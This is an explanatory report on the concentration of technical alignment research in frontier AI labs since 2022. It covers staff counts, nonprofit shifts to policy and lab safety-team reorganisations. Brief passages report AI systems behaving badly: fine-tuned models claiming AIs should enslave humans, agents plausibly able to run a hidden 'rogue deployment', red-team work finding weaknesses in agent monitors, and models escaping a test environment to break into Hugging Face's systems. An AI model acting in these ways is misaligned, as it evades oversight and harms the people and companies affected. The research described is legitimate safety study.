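# The Concentration of Technical Alignment Research in Frontier AI Labs Since 2022

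## Who does technical alignment research, and where it stood in 2022

Technical alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Some of it takes place inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rest is independent research, led by people who do not work for a frontier lab. They are staff of nonprofits, universities and government institutes, or individuals who live on grants. "Independent" refers only to employment, and many of these people still depend on a lab for access to its models, and some for money.

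In 2022, more technical alignment research was probably done outside the frontier labs than inside them. Since then, the labs' safety teams have grown, and several nonprofits have turned from technical research to policy. It is hard to tell whether technical work outside the labs has shrunk or the labs have simply outgrown it, partly because people define the field differently.

### What alignment researchers study

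Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, date the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when researchers used it for the problem that a very capable future system might pursue goals its makers never intended and hide this until they could no longer stop it. The phrase has since gained other meanings. Some people now call a system aligned if it reliably does its task, others if its use does not worsen bias, misinformation or other social ills. The definition above covers reliability and concerns about a takeover, but leaves most of the social questions to other fields. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a looser definition, under which an aligned system acts in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of a developer, a user or society as a whole.

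These meanings can conflict. Someone who wants a dependable chatbot will welcome any method that reduces hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Someone who worries about takeover may object, as Jha and colleagues point out, that the same method makes the model more competent, and perhaps better at scheming against its overseers. So a lab's paper on hallucinations can count as alignment research in one survey of the field and as nearly the opposite in another.

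The discovery of "emergent misalignment" is one example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

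In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had openly asked for it, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent a model's answers seem to express during training probably matters more than the insecure code itself. They then repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and study its parameters. This let them test the model after every ten steps of training, and the insecure-code and secure-code versions began to behave differently after about 40 steps. They could also fine-tune the base model, which has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. It showed the same effect, so a company's later safety training cannot be the sole cause.

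The study came from researchers at nonprofits, universities and the UK government's AI institute, none of whom listed a frontier lab as their affiliation. A team at OpenAI then took the question further in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), using material that outsiders did not have. The team could read GPT-4o's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. They also had "helpful-only" versions of OpenAI's models, which the company had never trained to refuse harmful requests.

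Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They shortlisted 1,000 features that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning, then tested each one by adding it to the running model. Ten features controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, especially one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned versions. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misbehaviour. Explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations in this way is called interpretability.

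Researchers outside the labs can both discover and explain such effects. Some found a similar "misalignment direction" inside open-weight models without help from OpenAI. The advantage OpenAI's team had was being able to look inside the model in which the effect first appeared.

### Where alignment shades into safety and governance

Technical safety research includes alignment, robustness (safe behaviour in unusual conditions or under deliberate attack), safeguards against misuse, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Teams at OpenAI and Anthropic combine alignment with other safety work. According to OpenAI's job advert *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, its Preparedness team tracks what new models can do and keeps safeguards against both misuse and misalignment on track. According to Anthropic's advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, one team works on both overseeing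 models more capable than people and defending against adversarial attacks. Outsiders can seldom tell from an organisation chart how many people at a lab do alignment in the narrow sense, and most counts of the field measure technical safety as a whole.

Governance work is research, advice and advocacy on laws, standards and institutions for AI. Evaluations, the tests that estimate how dangerous a model is, can be classed as either governance or technical work. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, was building tests of whether language models could seek power successfully. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, listed that project as technical alignment research. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, liked the project but classed it as governance,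 because it gains time and does not try to solve the technical problem. The project later became METR, now one of the better-known independent research groups, so the choice of category shifts many people between the technical and governance counts.

### Five kinds of home

The work a researcher can do depends a good deal on their employer. Employers differ in pay, compute (the processing power used to train, run and study models), access to models, and who decides what to publish.

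Frontier labs pay the most. Anthropic advertised its alignment post in early 2026 at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, plus equity. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts typical pay for a frontier-lab researcher at around $1 million a year, and that of a few stars above $30 million. These are rough estimates for AI researchers in general. A lab can also give its staff access to its own computing clusters and unreleased models, as the OpenAI study shows. In return, the company makes the final decision on what they publish. In 2022, some people outside the labs thought they published too much. Larsen, for example, wanted Anthropic to share less of its interpretability work because it could also help others build stronger models.

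Some nonprofits now pay salaries closer to those at the top labs than one might expect. METR's March 2026 advert *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000, and METR describes its base pay as competitive with the top labs. But nonprofits have no shares to offer, and shares in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary. Nonprofit researchers use the models that companies sell or release, plus any further access a lab agrees to give. They can mostly publish what they like, and some nonprofits publish a lot. FAR.AI's advert *Research Scientist* reports more than 40 papers since the nonprofit was founded in July 2022, and a staff of over 30.

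Epoch AI estimates that a university postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000, a twentieth of its figure for a frontier-lab researcher. Professors choose their own problems and publish freely, and doctoral students do much of the work. University groups can usually use only as much compute as a grant will cover, which rules out experiments on the scale of a frontier model.

Government institutes are the newest places to do technical alignment research, and none existed in 2022. The largest is Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government launched at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in 2023 with initial funding of £100 million. In its recruitment material, the institute promises privileged access to leading companies' models, priority on public computers worth over £1.5 billion, and opportunities to publish. On paper, this is closer to a lab's resources than anything a university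 has. To compete for staff, the institute has had to make exceptions to civil service pay scales. Tech Nation's *Research Manager Alignment*, a listing for a post there, offered £105,000 to £145,000, about half of it a special allowance for technical talent.

Individuals on grants also do alignment research. In 2022 Steven Byrnes worked full time and alone on how to align an AI that learns the way a human brain does, and three other people had taken up projects Byrnes had proposed. Larsen wrote most of the 2022 survey during a summer mentorship programme, SERI MATS. Such researchers have no manager and nobody to stop them publishing, but the only compute they have is what they can rent.

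Open-weight models matter a great deal to researchers outside the labs because they allow experiments that no company has to approve. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second update (2025) found that the best of them lagged less than a year behind the leading closed models. For some questions, even that lag is a handicap. Emergent misalignment appeared in about 50% of GPT-4.1's answers but was nearly absent in weaker models, so a researcher with only a small or dated model might have missed it.

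### The field in 2022

Technical alignment research was a small field at the end of 2022. Aschenbrenner repeated an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, plausible "if we're counting generously", compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. A survey by Larsen and Lifland from August 2022 gives an idea of where these researchers worked. OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers, DeepMind had 20 to 25 full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one person employed full time), and Anthropic, then a year old, had perhaps 35 technical staff in all. A handful of nonprofits worked outside these labs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had 11 research staff, who worked mostly on mathematical theory, Redwood Research had 12 to 15, the Center for AI Safety had 7 to 10, and ARC had three. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had about 20 FTE, and a few professors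 ran groups of seven to nine. Conjecture, a London start-up of about 20 people, was also independent of the large labs.

The groups for which the survey gives a number add up to roughly 85 to 90 people at the three labs and 140 to 160 elsewhere, which would put the labs' share of the total at a little over a third. This estimate is uncertain because the survey mixes employees with students, includes one person's summer project, and covers few academics, whose work its authors said they did not know well. Counts of a single company could also differ widely. A few months later, Aschenbrenner put OpenAI's team at about seven, counting only people working on how to align systems smarter than their supervisors.

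Among independent groups, funding was more concentrated than staff. The foundation Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) was by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and a nonprofit it turned down had few other sources of funding.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Much of the chatbot's usefulness came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers had helped develop that method, and by early 2023, as Aschenbrenner noted, all the labs used it or some variant. This kind of alignment work was now part of making a product, so companies had a commercial reason to hire for it. The commercial race also drove up pay for AI researchers of every kind. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cite a reported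 offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher, and argue that academia is already losing out. Governments also began to want advice on AI, and some of the people best placed to give it worked at technical nonprofits.

### What "moving into the labs" could mean

The claim that alignment research has moved into the labs combines several questions. One is whether independent technical work has declined in absolute terms since 2022, with fewer people doing it or less being published. A nonprofit's shift to policy is evidence of a decline only if new groups did not replace the technical work it dropped.

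The share of researchers working outside the labs can fall even while their number grows. Suppose that 150 people worked outside the labs and 90 inside. If the outside number doubles and the inside number quadruples, the lab share rises from 38% to 55%. Both figures are needed, because the share alone would suggest that independent research had shrunk, and the headcount alone would hide the labs' faster growth.

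Neither number shows whether it matters where the work is done. Moving into the labs gives researchers better models and more compute, which would be mostly good news if it didn't also change what they study and publish. There is some reason to think it does. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that the three labs had published between January 2022 and July 2024. In three areas, they found little or no work from the labs and did not expect the companies' incentives to grow much stronger, so research on those problems depends on people outside the labs.

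## Which independent organisations turned to policy

Of the independent groups considered here, only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) can fairly be said to have given up on technical research and turned to policy since 2022. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and FAR.AI took up policy work but kept doing research. The evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) became METR, which does technical work to inform the decisions of governments and companies. ARC itself continued to work on theory, and Redwood Research also stayed technical. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

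### MIRI: conversion to policy

MIRI had worked on alignment since about 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main work.

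MIRI was already cutting back on technical research in 2022. It spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and supported its older research programmes on a smaller scale. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and explained the change in a January 2024 update. It now aimed to get governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain its views to a wide audience, and to keep funding some research, probably as a lower priority than the other two. It changed strategy because it had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because the public and policymakers had given it some hope in politics by taking warnings about extinction more seriously in 2023 than it expected. It still thought policy was very unlikely to work, but wrote that "all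 other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed".

Lack of money was not among MIRI's reasons for turning to policy. It expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). It was less sure that the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund policy work.

One MIRI researcher dissented in a note to the strategy update. The researcher accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and wanted more staff for experimental work. The researcher also proposed technical research that regulators could use, for example on how to write safety standards around measurable quantities, and argued that organisations outside the labs should help produce it. A reader of the update worried instead that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical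 research.

By December 2025, MIRI's two main teams were a communications team with about seven full-time staff and the Technical Governance Team (MIRI, 2025). The latter does governance work that requires technical knowledge, such as studying whether governments could monitor the compute used for frontier AI. It has also drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI continued to support "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. It expected to spend roughly $8 million in 2026, including about $2.3 million on research, a category that also covers most of its governance work.

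MIRI's turn to policy looks lasting. The institute reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that new gifts, including $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had roughly tripled its reserves and would let it hire with more confidence. Its recent work includes a news channel about AI and a memo, updated in October 2026, on China's willingness to take part in global AI governance.

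### FHI: closure by its university

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that its alignment work covered how to isolate a dangerous AI, how to build systems that people can interrupt or correct, and how a machine could learn human values from human behaviour. Its researchers also worked on biosecurity, ethics and the far future. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. The largest team studied AI governance and was FHI's main policy group. It left in 2021, three years before FHI closed, to become the Centre for the Governance of AI, because it wanted to escape the university's restrictions.

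The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. Senior and junior researchers left, and FHI could not replace them. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. In its closing statement, FHI attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy had granted FHI in 2018 remained unspent, partly because of the hiring freezes.

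Oxford has said little publicly except that it regularly reviews how it organises research. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough reports that the university told Bostrom it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Former staff told Ough they believed the restrictions were a deliberate attempt to throttle their work. But some former staff also blamed the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI had suffered badly for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom in his 2021 resignation letter for putting personal research ahead of relations with the university.

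There was also a scandal in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, which a critic had found. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says he later asked the university whether the email had contributed to the closure and was told it had not. Oxford has not contradicted this.

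None of these accounts attributes FHI's closure to its researchers losing faith in technical work or preferring policy. Some former staff continued technical work elsewhere. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first technical safety researchers, co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI, and Owain Evans leads Truthful AI, an independent research group. Toby Ord and Eric Drexler work on AI governance, and others joined the commercial labs, think tanks and government agencies.

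### CAIS and FAR.AI: policy added to research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was a small technical group in 2022. In *AISN #45* (2024), it described its work as having three pillars: research, field-building (bringing new people into the subject) and advocacy. It explained this breadth by its mission to reduce "societal-scale risks from AI". Its review of the year still listed research first. One highlight was its work on "circuit breakers", a method that interrupts a model when it starts to produce dangerous output, such as help with a crime. This is technical safety research, although it concerns misuse more than alignment in the narrow sense.

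FAR.AI added policy work while its research team was growing. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced a plan to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, to work on robustness, deception by models, and formal safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). The same money would pay for a new technical governance division. FAR.AI had already held a two-day AI policy conference in Washington in 2025, where more than 150 researchers, other experts and policymakers discussed subjects from chip export controls to safety evaluations. The conference aimed to connect AI research with practical policy, according to the press release in *AI in 2025* (2025).

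Despite the conference and the new division, FAR.AI does not belong among the groups that turned to policy. It planned to add more technical staff than MIRI had on its whole research team in 2022.

### METR: technical work redirected to inform policy

ARC Evals, the ARC team that tested models for power-seeking, announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it became METR in December. METR said the team left because its incubation period at ARC was ending. The theory team stayed at ARC, so neither group had to give up its own work for the other's.

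METR now describes its mission as finding and publishing evidence about what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". Much of this evidence goes to policymakers. METR has answered US government consultations since 2023, gives technical help to the European AI Office, and proposed an approach to company safety policies that many developers have since adopted. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents.

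The work behind this advice is still technical. METR lists 25 technical staff. In March 2026 one METR employee reported on three weeks spent attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported on a similar test at OpenAI. Both tests found new weaknesses. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), studied the most capable internal models at four companies and concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

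METR's research has also moved closer to alignment. It used to measure mainly what agents could do, but more recently it has studied whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) included plans to begin work in 2026 on safety cases that deal with alignment.

METR therefore redirected the use of its results. It is not a case of technical decline, however its evaluations are classified. If they count as governance, as Aschenbrenner thought, METR's departure from ARC took no alignment researchers out of the field. If they count as technical work, METR is an independent technical group that has grown a great deal.

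### ARC, Redwood and others that stayed technical

After the evaluation team left, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept publishing theoretical work, including a paper on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. ARC paused hiring in January 2024. Paul Christiano returned as executive director in 2026 and wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation was hiring again and would probably grow rapidly over the following months.

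ARC wants to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in new situations. Christiano points out that, at present, finding out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem requires running the model and counting. ARC hopes to calculate such rates from the model's internal workings, and eventually to use the explanations to train models differently. The approach depends on good explanations existing, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and on finding them being not much harder than training the network was, which he thinks is less likely than not. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

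Christiano and MIRI both take the danger seriously but draw nearly opposite conclusions about technical work. MIRI wants to buy time because it thinks research is too slow. Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and that a delay would probably last months or years, not decades. He expects people to be busy with immediate threats during that chaotic period, so he wants researchers to develop an alternative now. Christiano heads one of the most theoretical alignment groups, but he also spends one day a week at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a list based on government roles would class him under policy.

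Redwood Research still describes itself as a research nonprofit that studies the risks of powerful AI and ways to reduce them. In June 2026 it published a study that used 43 benchmarks to test how well models can reason without writing out their steps. This matters for safety because developers read those steps to catch dangerous plans. Redwood has lost at least one prominent researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, but he remains in independent research as a member of METR's technical staff.

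The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a smaller nonprofit, also changed direction without turning to policy. In 2025 it refocused its research on the personas that AI models adopt and on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. It sought $400,000 to expand in 2026, partly to do more empirical work.

### How much of the independent effort turned to policy

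Among these organisations, only MIRI replaced most of its technical alignment research with policy work. Its 11 research staff in 2022 were about 7 or 8% of the 140 to 160 people whom Larsen and Lifland's survey placed outside the three big labs. Even if all 11 had stopped technical work, FAR.AI's planned expansion alone would have more than replaced them. MIRI also began to cut back in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so events since 2022 don't fully explain its shift.

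Numbers understate the loss in one respect. MIRI worked on mathematical theory that did not depend on any present-day model, and neither METR's evaluations nor FAR.AI's robustness work replaces that. ARC also does theory, but it tries to explain trained neural networks, which is a different problem. MIRI was also one of the oldest alignment groups, and its public loss of hope may have discouraged people who never worked there, as the reader of its strategy update feared, though staff lists would not show this.

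Of these organisations, one prominent group switched to policy, and several others now do more to inform or influence policy while continuing technical research. That is a much weaker finding than "independent effort turned to policy". The cases also cover only a handful of well-known organisations, leaving out most university groups and the many new governance organisations. Across the whole field, policy work could have grown faster than technical work even if few researchers switched.

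## How the labs' safety teams grew, split and were reorganised

The labs' safety teams may have outgrown independent technical research too, but their growth is harder to track than that of the nonprofits because the companies keep reorganising their staff. Google DeepMind's main safety team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024. OpenAI set up one safety team after another and later dissolved or merged most of them. Anthropic divides the work among alignment, interpretability and safeguards teams, but there are few good figures for the size of these teams.

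### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team is the company's main group working on technical ways to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of thinking.) In August 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which made it about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023. When a reader asked how many people that meant, a team member replied that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted as part of the team.

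Dividing that range by 1.9 gives 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, which fits the 20 to 25 FTE in Larsen and Lifland's August 2022 survey. This makes the growth figures more believable, although the team admitted it had chosen its boundary somewhat arbitrarily.

The range of 30 to 50 left out people who worked on the safety of current products or on defending models against attack. A separate Gemini Safety group, for example, ran automated attacks on Gemini, Google's main family of models, to find its weaknesses. DeepMind did not strictly separate the two groups' work, and some projects could have belonged to either.

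By July 2026 the boundary was even harder to draw. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets rules for testing models for severe dangers and deciding what protections to add. According to *A Summary of Recent Work* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), the AGI safety team did much of the work itself in August 2024, when DeepMind had only just published the first version. Two years later the work was "spread across a huge number of teams across Google".

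Some of Google's safety work depends on other teams. Interpretability researchers can by themselves develop a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags signs of misuse. But running it on Gemini's real traffic means changing many parts of the software that serves the model, so engineers well outside the safety team have to take part. Google's security staff also helped build monitoring for the AI agents the company uses internally. The risk assessment for Gemini 3 Pro combined the safety team's tests of whether a model can act stealthily with other teams' tests for manipulation and cyberattacks.

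The safety team has moved closer to product development. One of its newer groups, Deep Alignment, works with Gemini's developers to get its methods into the released models, which is part of a wider change in DeepMind's research priorities. More people at Google do some frontier safety work than in 2024, but Shah and Farquhar give no new headcount, so the core team could have doubled again or stayed the same size.

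### OpenAI's Superalignment team and the 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find out how people could control an AI more intelligent than all humans combined. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. By December the team was one of three safety groups. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company had stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division. Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Preparedness would assess the dangers of new models, and Superalignment would continue working on the longer-term problem.

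The Superalignment team had about 25 members when it ended in May 2024. That suggests fast growth from the seven or so people in Aschenbrenner's narrow count, but some of the increase may have come from OpenAI moving its other alignment researchers into the new team.

OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would be a smaller share of the total as OpenAI secured more. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date, it owed the team 20 units over four years, which would be 2% of the total if OpenAI went on to secure 1,000 units.

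The wording also didn't specify when OpenAI would provide the compute. One person familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

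Kahn spoke to about half a dozen such people, and all of them said the team never received anything close to 20%. It had an ordinary compute allocation, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could apply for extra compute, which OpenAI called "flex", but its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published work in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

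Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023. That month Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but OpenAI rehired Altman after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence in the company to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

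Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026, put the team's share of compute at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But the accounts agree that the team was short of compute, and Leike said publicly on leaving that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

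A share of 1% or 2% in the first year would match the most back-loaded reading that Kahn's source suggested. On that reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team after ten months. This is a weak defence, because a pledge that provides almost no compute for three years is of little use to researchers with experiments to run now, and OpenAI closed the team long before the fourth year.

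Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach that relied more on testing the models under development and less on theory about how to make future ones safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and thought practical experience would show them how to proceed.

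OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its wider research arm, where they would work alongside the people building the models, and this was a reasonable argument for the change. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the argument seriously but still thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority under the new structure.

The number of people working on the problem seems to have fallen that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. This is one former employee's estimate and leaves out most work on the safety of current products, but it covers the kind of research that Superalignment was meant to expand.

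### OpenAI's later reorganisations

OpenAI closed two more teams over the next two years, but neither closure provides much evidence about technical research. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. That team mostly advised on policy and on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI.

The second was the Mission Alignment team, which Altman set up in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams and given Achiam the title of "chief futurist". The team was probably less connected to Superalignment than TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* suggests by calling it the successor. According to Platformer, its purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone.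 OpenAI's own description, quoted in Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026), also mentioned keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Even if all seven members did technical work, the team was less than a third the size of Superalignment.

The reorganisation of July 2026 affected far more people. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and head of alignment. Her title changed to vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

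OpenAI gave two reasons. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, wrote in a memo obtained by *Wired*'s Maxwell Zeff that the company was training models faster and releasing them much closer together, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen also wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models and launches. Researchers involved from the start can help decide how to train a model, while those who first see it shortly before release mainly choose whether to object.

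According to TNW, critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product. Under the new structure, the head of research is responsible both for finishing models and for settling any conflict between the schedule and a safety concern. Several other safety leaders also left that summer, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that *Wired* described the reorganisation of the alignment teams as messy.

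In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, replying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all of whom reported to Jain (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The *Financial Times* had described much the same arrangement for biological and cyber risks, with senior staff in existing teams taking on each subject. The two accounts differ mainly over whether these people still form a team.

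OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in 2025, when it said that several teams shared its preparedness work and a committee called the Safety Advisory Group oversaw safety decisions. It still hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness. Scandinaro stayed at the company after July but moved to a narrower subject, the implications of AI that improves itself.

OpenAI was meanwhile putting more people on safety. That July, its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and put significantly more compute into monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning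 a model writes out before it acts. It did not say how many people had moved or for how long. OpenAI may well have been doing more safety work in August than in June, although an outsider comparing its organisation charts for the two months would have guessed it was doing less.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Larsen and Lifland estimate that Anthropic had about 35 technical staff in 2022. That figure is only an upper limit on its safety staff at the time, so it can't be used to measure how much the safety teams have grown since. Those teams probably have more than 35 people combined today, but how many more is uncertain.

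Anthropic's safety work has three main parts. Chris Olah, one of the company's founders, built up the interpretability team. Jan Leike joined the alignment team within weeks of leaving OpenAI, to work on much the same problems as before. The safeguards team deals with misuse. Its best-known method, constitutional classifiers, uses filters trained on written rules to catch dangerous requests and answers.

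Leike and Scandinaro moved in opposite directions, which shows why adding up departures can mislead. When a safety researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI's team shrinks, but the total number of safety researchers at the labs stays the same, as does the number doing independent research.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, rated Anthropic's safety practices above those of its competitors, giving it a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. The grades cover published policies, testing and governance as well as research, so a company could improve its grade without hiring more researchers.

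Meta, for example, rose from sixth place to fourth with a D+. The reviewers credited its more detailed safety framework and its rewards for people who find dangerous flaws, but neither is much evidence of the size of its research staff. They gave Meta an F for its work on existential risk.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, got an F overall. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there and urged the company to build one. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, which had questions on safety teams, so it may employ some safety staff who are invisible from outside. Even so, there is little sign that technical alignment research has moved to xAI. The growth in the labs is mostly a matter of three companies.

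### Safety jobs beside other jobs

Job adverts are one of the few ways to compare a lab's hiring for different kinds of work. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classifies the jobs that leading AI companies were advertising in early March 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
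| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research roles, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson don't separate safety from other research, so their analysis gives no figure for safety hiring, but it does allow a rough upper limit for OpenAI. The company was advertising 21 jobs in chip development, or 3% of its openings, which implies about 700 openings in all. About 50 of these would have been in research and nearly 200 in sales. Any safety research jobs would be among the 50, unless Denain and Hutcheson classed a few under engineering or another heading, which is quite possible for jobs that involve building safeguards.

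These figures are counts of job adverts, and one advert for a research engineer can lead to ten hires or none. The percentages show only the mix of openings, so rapid growth in sales hiring can shrink the research share even while research hiring grows.

Columnists and critics have tended to compare the number of safety staff with the rest of the company, as *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) did in March. This is a fair test of a lab's priorities, but a poor test of whether the labs have outgrown independent research, because they are so much larger than the nonprofits. If a fifth of OpenAI's 50 or so research openings were for safety, those ten posts would make up less than 2% of its hiring, but filling them would add nearly as many people as MIRI had on its research staff in 2022.

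### Separate and embedded teams

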